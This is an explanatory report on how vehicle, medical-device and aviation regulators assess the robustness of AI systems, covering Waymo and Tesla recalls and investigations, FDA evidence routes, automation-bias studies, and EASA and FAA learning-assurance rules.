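Waymo recalled about 3,800 driverless cars in May 2026 because, on roads with higher speed limits, they could slow down for floodwater and then drive into it. An empty car had done this in San Antonio in April. Adding rain to test images would not have revealed the problem, because such a test checks whether the car behaves the same in worse conditions, and here it had to behave differently. Even if the camera sees the water clearly, the car may misjudge its depth, because a shallow puddle can look much like a metre of floodwater. A useful test therefore needs water of different depths on roads with different speed limits, and should require the car to stop or turn back when the water is deep.

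Waymo reportedly first limited where and when its cars drove if flooding was likely, while it worked on a lasting fix. Safety engineers call this narrowing the operational design domain. It can reduce the risk quickly, but only if the company learns of a flood before one of its cars reaches it.

Another Waymo recall in 2026 concerned construction zones on freeways, where cones can send traffic across painted lines and the map may be out of date. Good results in city road works are weak evidence for freeways, because the car has to interpret the scene from much farther away. With a half-second reaction time and braking at 4 metres per second squared, a car needs about 21 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour and about 120 metres from 65. At 120 metres, a cone covers only a few pixels in many cameras. Waymo reportedly suspended freeway trips while it worked on the problem.

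The Tesla case concerns Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that the UN rules wouldn't cover because the driver must keep watching the road. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 it moved the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars, the last stage before it can ask for a recall. The analysis isn't a finding that the cars are defective and doesn't by itself require Tesla to change anything.

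The investigation concerns whether the system detects when its cameras' view is too poor and warns the driver in time, which is the function of a runtime monitor. A tester would need to measure both whether the warning comes and how early. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels 87 metres in the three seconds a driver might need to take over. If fog limits the camera's view to 60 metres, a warning that comes only when an obstacle appears will be too late, so the system has to detect the fog itself.

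## What must the maker of a medical device show?

American carmakers certify their own cars, but most makers of medical AI need a decision from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell it. How much evidence they need depends on the device's class and its route to market. Class I covers low-risk products such as bandages, class II covers most software that reads scans, and class III covers products such as pacemakers, whose failure could kill. A class III device normally needs *premarket approval*, for which the maker must show that the device itself is safe and effective. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the *De Novo* route. Most other devices that need a review take the *510(k)* route, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a device already on the market.

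*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the 903 AI devices that the FDA had listed by the end of August 2024. 877 had taken the 510(k) route, 22 the De Novo route, and two had premarket approval. The 510(k) route doesn't always require a clinical test, because the maker argues that the device is similar to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. If the predicate is acceptable, and the new device has the same use and raises no new safety questions, the new device should be acceptable too.

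This reasoning is weaker for trained models than for scalpels, because two models with the same purpose and the same average accuracy can fail on different patients. The predicate doesn't have to contain AI, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). Windecker and colleagues point out that it can also be a device its maker has voluntarily recalled. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI that measures plaque in heart arteries, concludes that clearance shows neither that patients benefit nor that two cleared products would give comparable measurements.

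### What the FDA's draft guidance recommends

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* is the FDA's most detailed account of the evidence it wants for AI devices. The agency published it as a draft in January 2025 and had not finalized it by October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is now a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, up from second-tier the year before (FDA, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*). McCarty (2025), in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*, reports that two trade associations complained that the draft partly repeats existing guidance. Even the final version will only make recommendations, so a maker may satisfy the law in another way.

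The test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data, and the developers should not have access to the test data. The FDA suggests that three hospitals or health systems in different parts of the United States may be enough. Makers may clean their training data, but they should process test data only as the finished product would. If a maker removes blurred scans from the test but the product accepts them in use, the test results will be better than the product's actual performance.

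The maker should also report results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, severity of disease, hospital and equipment. A subgroup has to be large enough for a firm conclusion only if the maker claims a particular performance for it. In an invented example, a model finds 380 of 400 tumours, or 95 per cent, but only 16 of the 20 in images from one brand of scanner. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that brand runs from 56 to 94 per cent, so the model could do nearly as well with that brand as with others, or could miss almost half the tumours.

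The draft covers *repeatability* (whether the same device gives the same result on repeated measurements) and *reproducibility* (whether the result holds with another operator or machine). A maker could scan a *phantom*, an artificial body part with known properties, several times on several machines. Only one sentence of the draft covers robustness to foreseeable changes in inputs and conditions of use, and it ties the amount of testing to the risk. A maker of X-ray software could use the severity curves described earlier to test for blur and noise, but the FDA sets no levels or pass marks.

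Performance can also change after the sale, for example when a hospital buys new scanners or its patients get older. The FDA recommends that makers have a plan to detect such changes, correct them and tell users. But it generally doesn't require them to submit a monitoring plan with a 510(k) application, the route nearly all AI devices take to market.

The security threats listed in the FDA's draft include poisoned training data, theft of the model, and inputs altered to deceive it. The FDA suggests adversarial training and asks makers to explain how they handle any loss of accuracy. For testing, it recommends at least penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the system, and *fuzz tests*, which feed it malformed files. Neither would normally find an adversarial example, because an altered scan is still a valid file. A maker that takes altered scans seriously should therefore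 also test with the adaptive attacks described earlier.

Models that generate text raise further questions because they can respond differently to the same prompt each time. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on these models, which sets no requirements. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the FDA's idea of a "competency assessment", modelled on the training of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation.

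### Updates agreed in advance

A maker that retrains its model may need a new FDA application, which discourages repairs. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (final version, August 2025), the maker can describe future updates in a plan included in its original application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release those updates without applying again. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) lists the plan's three parts: the changes, the methods for developing and testing each one, and an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks.

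One of the FDA's examples is software that reads chest X-rays and moves patients with a possibly misplaced feeding tube up the radiologist's queue. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model to find more misplaced tubes and to extend it to new X-ray machines. After the update, the model must reach the higher detection rate set in the plan, and its performance on the new machines must be statistically equivalent to that on the old ones.

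The FDA gives no figures for this example, but suppose the plan allows a difference of up to 3 percentage points between machines. The model finds 94 per cent of 600 misplaced tubes on the old machines and 93.5 per cent of 600 on the new ones. Statisticians commonly test equivalence with a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference, which here runs from 2.8 points worse on the new machines to 1.8 points better. This is within the limit, so the update passes. With the same rates but only 150 tubes for each group of machines, the interval would run from about 5 points worse to 4 points better, and the update would fail for lack of evidence.

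If the maker also trains the software to find collapsed lungs, it needs to file a new application, even if the new function is accurate, because the plan didn't include it. The maker may also need to file one if it makes a planned change but doesn't follow the agreed test method. It should also test each update on fresh data.

Plans may also allow updates that are automatic or that differ between hospitals. A local update could help a hospital with unusual patients, but tests of that hospital's version would provide little evidence about another's. Other countries may follow the American approach, since an international forum of device regulators has agreed on principles for such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

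### Section 524B and the European rules

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes cybersecurity a legal duty, whereas the AI draft only makes recommendations. Since 2023 it has applied to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The maker must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale, maintain processes that keep the device secure, and supply updates. It must also list the device's software components, including open-source ones. If someone discovers a flaw in a common image-reading library, these lists show which devices use that library, but they don't show whether a device's model misreads altered scans.

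The European Union's medical device regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs a diagnosis or treatment is usually at least class IIa, and it belongs in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, a notified body examines the maker's quality system and technical file before the device goes on sale. The maker needs a clinical evaluation and must keep collecting evidence afterwards. The regulation requires software to be repeatable and reliable for its intended use, but it doesn't specify how much accuracy a model may lose on an unfamiliar scanner, so the maker has to propose and defend a limit. From August 2028 the notified body will also check that the device meets the AI Act's requirements. Outsiders can see less about AI devices in Europe than in the United States, because Europe had no dedicated public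 list of them when Windecker and colleagues did their study.

### When a model moves to another hospital

*Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known demonstration of the problem. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions and measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. A model trained on X-rays from two of the institutions had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two, but 0.815 on images from the third.

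Pneumonia appeared in 34 per cent of the images from one training hospital and about 1 per cent of those from the other. Ranking the images only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could identify the hospital almost perfectly, partly from features such as the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of an X-ray. The pneumonia model could therefore score well by recognising the hospital, but this did not help at the third institution.

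Even if a model works equally well everywhere, a larger share of its alarms will be false where the disease is rarer. Suppose a model detects 90 per cent of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90 per cent of other patients. Its alarms are right 82 per cent of the time where 34 per cent of patients have pneumonia, but only 10 per cent of the time where 1.2 per cent have it.

Newer and larger models still pick up on which hospital an image came from. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models Are Unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models that convert images of tissue into lists of numbers, which other programs use for diagnosis. They checked whether the images that a model treated as most similar shared the same biology or came from the same hospital. Biology outweighed the hospital in only one of the ten models, and only slightly. Hospitals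 stain and scan tissue differently, so a cancer detector built on such a model could learn to recognize the stain instead of the disease.

Patient data other than images also shift. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, using a model that predicts deaths in hospital. It found significant shifts linked to the type of hospital, where patients were admitted from and which laboratory tests were in use. Its monitoring method compares incoming data with earlier data, so it can raise an alarm before anyone knows which patients died.

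Patients can also differ within one hospital. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, tested models on five collections of chest X-rays from around the world. The models missed disease in disadvantaged groups more often than radiologists did, and the gap was even wider for groups such as Black women.

### How many authorised devices passed an outside test?

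Windecker and colleagues found a clinical performance study in the public record for only 505 of the 903 devices. According to the documents, another 218 had no such study, and there was no information either way for the rest. Only 41 of the 505 studies were described as prospective, meaning that researchers planned the study before collecting the data, and another 12 were randomised trials. Results by sex were available for 29 per cent of the studies and by age for 23 per cent.

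Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used GPT-4.1 to read 1,227 public summaries of FDA decisions from 1995 to 2025. The share that mentioned tests at more than one site rose from 20 per cent to over 50 per cent, while the share that mentioned prospective tests stayed at around 10 per cent. Its answers on multi-site testing matched human readers' answers in 86 to 90 per cent of the summaries people checked, so the upward trend is more reliable than any exact figure. Some makers may also have run tests that their summaries leave out. A test at several sites isn't necessarily external, since the same hospitals may have supplied the training data.

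Research models, which may not be authorised for sale, are tested on outside data far more often in some fields than in others. *From promise to practice*, a review of AI for abdominal scans, found that fewer than 20 per cent of more than 220 validation studies used outside data. In *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, a review of 91 brain imaging studies, the share was 76 per cent. Even where outside tests are common, a buyer can't assume that a particular device had one, and should ask which hospitals supplied the data.

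### Who would alter a scan?

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) showed that an attacker can change a stored scan convincingly enough to fool people as well as software. They trained a program to add lung tumours to CT scans or remove them, and asked three radiologists to read the results. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99 per cent of the scans with added tumours and declared 94 per cent of those with removed tumours healthy. Even after learning of the attack, the radiologists misread 60 per cent of the scans with added tumours and 87 per cent of those with removed tumours. With a hospital's permission, the team also planted a small device there and intercepted scans on the network.

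This attack changes what the scan shows, so it would fool even a perfectly robust model. Robustness tests cover adversarial examples, which leave the visible anatomy unchanged, but they do not cover this attack. If the scanner's operator is honest, a digital signature can address both kinds of attack, because it reveals whether anyone has changed a file since the scanner created it.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) give billing as one possible motive for altering medical scans. If an insurer uses a model to decide whether a scan justifies an operation, a clinic that earns money from operations can earn more by altering borderline scans. A company running a drug trial could make tumours appear to shrink, and a patient could fake an injury for an insurance claim. Someone might also want to harm a particular patient, such as a politician.

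Most of these people have easier options. A dishonest clinic can submit another patient's scan or write a false report, and a criminal inside a hospital's network can usually earn more by locking its files and demanding a ransom. Subtle attacks become more attractive when a model decides on payments without a person looking at the scan, because the fraudster only has to fool the model. Insurers' software should therefore be a high priority for testing against attack, although it may not count as a medical device.

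### What recalls and injury reports can prove

Makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, typically a little over a year after authorisation. Windecker and colleagues' figures give these recall rates:

| Group of devices | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Documents state there was no study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |

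Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as those with one, but this doesn't prove that a study would have prevented the recalls. Devices with hardware had a much higher recall rate, probably in part because they have more parts that can break, and they may also have been less likely to have a clinical study. An AI scanner can be recalled for a faulty cable, which has nothing to do with its AI. Recall counts are also a poor measure of robustness failures that nobody noticed.

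The FDA's database of adverse events has similar limits. A report means that someone suspected a device of causing or contributing to harm, or that the device malfunctioned. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reclassify 1,841 reports on AI devices by type of event, and its classifications differed from the makers' in 119. Four people then reviewed the six of these that involved a death. All four agreed that three events the makers had filed as deaths should have been filed as malfunctions, and that one filed as an injury should have been filed as a death. In that case, a 78-year-old stroke patient vomited and stopped breathing during an MRI scan, and staff couldn't see her distress because the equipment around her head and the position of the camera blocked their view. The account doesn't attribute her death to an AI model.

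Many other reports concerned a faulty ultrasound probe. Makers tended to file these under poor image quality, which sounds like a software problem, while GPT-4.1 classified them as "defective component". Counting reports therefore gives a poor estimate of how often AI harms patients, and the true figure could be higher or lower. If a model and a radiologist both miss a tumour, the patient may learn of it years later, and perhaps nobody will think to report the software. To establish the cause, investigators would also need to know what the doctor did with the model's output.

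### Does a doctor's review make up for a fragile model?

Makers often argue that a model's errors matter less because a clinician makes the final decision. American law partly reflects this argument. Some software that advises clinicians isn't legally a device if they can review the basis for its recommendations, though software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this exemption. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on the exemption by removing *automation bias*, people's tendency to trust a machine too much, from one of the four criteria, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026). Under another criterion, it still counts against the software if the clinician must decide quickly, because that leaves less time to question the recommendation, according to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026).

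Good evidence shows that clinicians and AI can work well together. In the Swedish MASAI trial, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. The AI sorted the X-rays by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut readings by 44 per cent, with almost no increase in false alarms. This is strong evidence for that model in that programme, but the trial didn't test what happens when the model starts to fail.

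Other researchers have tested this by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced chose the right grade 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced chose the right grade 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong.

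In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues also measured how accurately clinicians diagnosed without AI. They gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. A normal model raised this to 75.9 per cent, and a deliberately biased one lowered it to 61.7 per cent. One of the planted biases was a robustness failure, since the model diagnosed chronic lung disease whenever the X-ray was blurred. When clinicians also saw pictures showing which parts of the X-ray the biased model had used, their accuracy rose only to 64.0 per cent. The cases were presented online, and doctors at a bedside have more information and more at stake, so the effect in hospitals could be smaller.

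Long use of AI may also weaken the safeguard. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for finding growths during colonoscopy. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

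The experiments suggest that a clinician, like a runtime monitor, should count as a safeguard only to the extent that someone has measured how many of the model's errors it catches. The FDA's draft already recommends studies that compare how clinicians perform with and without the device. But if the model is wrong in only 2 per cent of cases, a 200-case study will contain about four errors, too few to show how clinicians respond to them. A tester can add scans from an unfamiliar machine on which the model is known to fail, without telling the clinicians which scans were added. Asking clinicians to record their own opinion before they see the model's may help them catch more errors, but it also uses up some of the time the software was supposed to save. Devices that patients use at home need more reliable models, because a patient is less likely than a clinician to recognise a questionable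 answer, as National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* (2026) notes.

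## What must an aircraft or avionics maker show?

To get approval for an airliner or a new cockpit instrument, engineers assign its software a *design assurance level* (DAL) from A to E, based on the worst credible effect of a failure. The level determines how thoroughly they have to specify, review and test the software.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
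|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | Every statement and branch, with proof that each condition in a decision matters |
| B | Hazardous, such as a few deaths or serious injuries | Every statement and branch |
| C | Major, such as a much higher workload for the crew | Every statement |
| D | Minor, such as slightly more work for the crew | No set share |
| E | No effect on safety | No requirement |

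The level depends on how the software is used. A runway detector might be level C if it only draws a box on a display that the pilot can check, but level A if it steers the aircraft onto the runway in fog.

### Why the usual software standard doesn't fit

EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept DO-178C as the standard for airborne software. Engineers who follow it write down what the software must do, break this into detailed requirements, and write code for each. A reviewer can then trace any line of code back to a requirement. A line with no requirement is suspicious because it may do something nobody asked for.

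Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who all work for aerospace manufacturers, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a trained model breaks this chain. A reviewer can trace the instruction "multiply and add" to the requirement "run the network", but can't trace any of the network's millions of parameters to the requirement "find the runway in haze".

The coverage tests in the table don't work for neural networks either. An ordinary program might warn the pilot when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. A test at 1,000 feet never runs the line that gives the warning, so the coverage tool reports a gap and the tester adds a test at 400 feet. But a neural network performs much the same calculations on every image, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage, and the tool won't reveal that none of the test images showed a wet runway at dusk.

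### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's solution is *learning assurance*. The maker has to show, with as much confidence as the system's level requires, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs as required, generalises to new data and is robust. Ordinary standards still apply to the rest of the aircraft.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down the left side and tests coming up the right. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. For an invented camera system that finds the runway and tells the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path, the steps would be roughly these:

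1. The maker states what the system must do and where. It might have to find the runway from 2 nautical miles away, in daylight, with visibility of at least 5 kilometres.
2. Engineers collect and label images, set requirements for their completeness, accuracy and labels, and check that the images meet them. If the operational design domain includes snow-covered runways, the images must too.
3. They choose the type of model, the performance measures and the training tools, and record enough detail to trace how each version came about.
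4. They train the model and compare versions on validation data.
5. They test the chosen version on separate data, which completes the first V.
6. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, document every change this involves, and show that none of the changes makes the model worse.
7. They test the converted model on that computer and then within the whole system. Independent reviewers also check the data and the learning process.

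The second V exists because a model can behave differently after it is converted to run on the aircraft's hardware. For example, if the system reports a runway only when its confidence is at least 0.5, and rounding lowers the score for one image from 0.503 to 0.497, the runway disappears from the display. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) lists as a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold on the aircraft's hardware. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) notes that makers using special chips for neural networks must also be able to predict how the chip behaves and verify that the translated program does the same thing as the original. If the maker later changes the chip, the maker has to work out which earlier evidence still applies.

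### Putting a number on generalisation

*Generalisation* is a model's ability to perform well on data it has not seen. Under one of EASA's objectives, LM-04, the maker must give a numerical limit on how much worse the model could do on such data. Learning theory offers formulas for this. One of the simplest says that, except with probability p, the error rate on new data exceeds the error rate on the training data by at most

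**√[(N · b · ln 2 + ln(1/p)) ÷ 2n]**

where N is the number of parameters, b is the number of bits that store each one, and n is the number of independent training examples. The formula allows for every network that those bits could describe, including the one that happened to fit the training data by luck.

For a small network with 13,000 32-bit parameters, trained on 100,000 examples, the formula limits the rise in error rate to 120 percentage points. An error rate can't rise by more than 100 points, so this limit is useless. Lowering it to 1 point would require 1.4 billion examples. More refined formulas give tighter limits, but EASA acknowledges in its guidance that such limits are usually too loose for large networks, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

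Fresh test data work much better because the model is already fixed, so the formula no longer has to allow for every possible network. With 30,000 independent test images, the measured error rate is within 0.8 percentage points of the true rate with 95 per cent confidence, however many parameters the model has. EASA's latest draft guidance sets one objective for the limit predicted in advance and another for the limit checked afterwards. Neither limit holds if the aircraft meets conditions unlike those in the data.

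### Stability and robustness

EASA expects the maker to show that the system is stable and that it is robust in adverse conditions. *Stability* means that a small change to an ordinary input causes only a small change in the output. For the runway system, faint camera noise might be allowed to move the reported approach path by at most a tenth of a degree. Adverse conditions include *edge cases*, in which one condition is rare or extreme, such as a very low sun, and *corner cases*, in which several conditions are, such as a very low sun over a wet runway.

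The learning process should also be stable, meaning that slightly different training data should not produce a very different model. Le and Cao's experiments with random seeds suggest this could be hard to show.

The maker must choose suitable performance measures and justify them. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects both varied, difficult tests and theoretical analysis. It also expects extra safety measures where nobody can fully explain how a model reaches its outputs.

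### What MLEAP tried

EASA needed to know whether makers could actually meet these objectives. In the two-year MLEAP project, Airbus Protect, the French national measurement laboratory LNE and Numalis looked for practical methods. EASA's *MLEAP*, the summary of their final report from May 2024, describes three test cases:

| Task | Target | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe air traffic controllers' speech | At most 10 per cent of words wrong | Noise, fast speech, and accents such as French and Chinese |
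| Find dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft | 95 per cent accuracy | Finding nearly all the damage |
| Replace the tables of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system | Reproduce the tables completely | No errors allowed |

The first two targets would need more work before they could serve as safety requirements. The instruction "Descend to flight level one two zero" has seven words. If each word independently has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, 52 per cent of such instructions will contain at least one error. A wrong digit could send an aircraft to the wrong altitude. Accuracy can also mislead in damage inspection. If only 2 per cent of photographs show damage, a program that always answers "no damage" is 98 per cent accurate.

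The consortium spent much of its effort on whether a dataset is complete and representative. It identified more than 15 factors that affect this and reviewed over 80 publications and tools. It tested the promising methods on small, simple datasets, then the better ones on larger datasets and finally on the aviation tasks.

The methods helped to organise an assessment, and the consortium rejected few of them. But most had been designed for other purposes, and none could isolate the effect of even some of the 15 factors. Experts still had to interpret every result. The methods worked to some extent on tables of numbers and on images, but produced nothing useful on speech. A maker therefore can't rely on one tool to show that its data are complete. The project also found that some measures meant to predict generalisation gave better scores to models that generalised worse.

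To assess robustness, the consortium examined whether performance stayed stable when inputs were noisy or corrupted. It distinguished changes to individual pixels from changes to objects, scenes and whole scenarios. The distinction matters for a damage detector, which might tolerate camera noise but mistake a reflection of the hangar lights for a dent. Numalis sells robustness tools, so it isn't a neutral judge of them, although LNE's involvement provides some balance. EASA has used early findings from the project in its guidance and planned to use the final report to write its rules (EASA, 2024).

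### Which rules are final?

EASA's rules for AI are still drafts. EASA classifies AI by how much control people hand over to it, separately from the assurance levels A to E. Level 1 AI assists a person, level 2 AI acts under human oversight, and level 3 AI operates with little or no human involvement.

| Document | What it covers | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal, NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | General requirements for level 1 and 2 AI | Comments closed in March; EASA had not yet published its replies in September |
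| Second proposal | How the requirements apply to each part of aviation | Planned for 2026; still to come in September |
| Third concept paper, proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Adds level 3 AI and more techniques | Comments closed on 12 August; still a draft |
| Joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983 | A method for learning assurance | Draft; publication planned for 31 December |

EASA's first proposal responds to the EU's AI Act and covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It applies to models that learn from labelled or unlabelled data, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the second proposal would apply this general framework to individual areas of aviation.

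EASA (2026) describes Issue 03 as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. The paper adds *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge. One of its ideas could reduce the evidence a maker needs. If a system makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower its assurance level by one step, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the paper's opening chapters. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would decide each case.

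The idea is reasonable for something like a device that warns pilots about aircraft they have not seen. If the evidence requirements were so demanding that nobody could sell one, pilots would have only their eyes. But the maker would have to prove the benefit before getting the reduction, because otherwise a weak study of the benefit could be used to justify fewer tests.

The joint standard comes from EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation, and its American counterpart SAE International. If the authorities recognise it, makers could use it to show compliance in both Europe and the United States, as they do with DO-178C. The first edition will cover only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. A maker whose hazard analysis results in level A or B can't use it, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The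 first edition also leaves out information security and human factors.

The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but in October EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The supporting material and use cases should follow in mid-2027, so early users may have to apply the standard without worked examples.

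Makers can proceed now under special conditions that EASA can set for a particular project, based on its published guidance. EASA initially accepts only models trained offline on labelled data, and none at assurance level A or B. A maker also can't claim a lower level for a model just because it is a small part of a larger system.

### Guidance first or products first?

EASA writes general guidance and then applies it to products, while the FAA starts with individual products and plans to generalise later. Under its 2024 roadmap, the FAA prefers to use existing methods wherever they work and to start with low-risk uses. When a product raises a new question, the FAA and the applicant agree on what evidence is needed in a document called an *issue paper*.

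Collins Aerospace used this process for a program that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A small neural network replaced an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose this function because it is only level D and the pilot can ignore the advice. The company described the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can meet its rules. The network had to meet the full requirements even though it was a small part of a larger program. Darren Cofer, one of the three people who reported the case, works for Collins.

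The FAA has also told the industry which properties of a trained model it wants measured. They include how closely outputs match the expected values, how large the error is likely to be on new data, and how confident the maker can be in that estimate. It also wants makers to measure how much the output changes when the input changes, show that their data cover the whole range of valid inputs, and examine what the model does outside that range. Robustness tests can provide much of this evidence.

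The main advantage of EASA's approach is that companies know what to prepare before they spend years on a design, and all face the same questions. But an authority that writes objectives before it has seen many products may ask for something nobody can deliver, such as a useful theoretical limit on a large network's errors. The FAA can learn from real products which evidence is informative, but lessons from one product may not apply to another. For example, experience with a level D program that gives altitude advice reveals little about a camera that guides a landing.

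The two agencies also disagree about what matters most. The FAA worries that the draft joint standard focuses on how developers work rather than on the finished model. The criticism is fair, because a perfect record of data collection doesn't prove that a network can find a runway. But tests of the finished model can't expose a labelling mistake that the training and test images share. A maker therefore needs both kinds of evidence, and it will have to do some of the work twice if the agencies ask for that evidence in different forms.

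The FAA's research already extends beyond low-risk products. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, published in July 2026, concerns a system at the strictest level. The paper uses an approach called Overarching Properties, in which the maker argues that the requirements capture what people need, that the system meets those requirements, and that anything else it does is harmless. The research doesn't approve any product.

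### Why traffic detectors are harder

Collins could compare its network's output with that of the algorithm it replaced. No such reference exists for a camera system that detects other aircraft. Two examples of these systems are PilotEye, which the avionics maker Avidyne developed with Daedalean, and Daedalean's own Ailumina Vista. They can help pilots notice aircraft that don't broadcast their position, but their makers have had to postpone certification more than once.

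The task is difficult partly because aircraft approach each other quickly and look small at a distance. Two light aircraft flying towards each other at 120 knots each close at 4 nautical miles a minute, so a detector that finds the other aircraft at 2 nautical miles gives the pilot 30 seconds to react. At that distance, an 11-metre wingspan is about 11 pixels wide in a camera with 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree field of view, and the fuselage is only a few pixels high. A bird or a speck of dirt on the lens can look much the same.

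Test hours are a poor measure of how well such a detector works. By the rule of three, testers need about 60 independent encounters without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of aircraft. Ordinary flights may include few close encounters, so testers have to send up a second aircraft and stage encounters with different backgrounds, light and angles. Hours in an empty sky are still useful for counting false alarms, because a pilot who gets too many may stop looking at the display.

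### A network with a safety net

The collision-avoidance system ACAS X is unusual because its right answers are already known. Its designers calculated the best advice for each combination of distances, angles and other values on a grid. Researchers have proved particular properties of the neural networks that imitate these large tables, but these proofs don't guarantee that a network always gives the same advice as the table.

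Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, add a conventional safeguard called a *safety net*. They run the finished network on every point of the grid and list the correct advice for each point where the network is wrong. In flight, the program first rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point. If that point is on the list, the program uses the stored advice; otherwise it runs the network. The combination therefore gives the right advice at every grid point, however poor the network is, though a worse network needs a longer list.

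The researchers used the whole table for both training and testing, which would normally be a serious mistake. Here it is acceptable because the table contains every input the program will ever look up, so the network never has to generalise. They tested the design on two simplified open-source systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents:

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
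|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Correct without the safety net | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions stored (approximate) | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Total size | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |

Both systems would fit on a flight computer with 512 megabytes of memory. On a workstation processor, each piece of advice took less than 0.1 milliseconds, while ACAS X needs one per second. Christensen and colleagues argue that the design meets several of EASA's objectives by construction, including the limit on generalisation error, which becomes zero on the grid.

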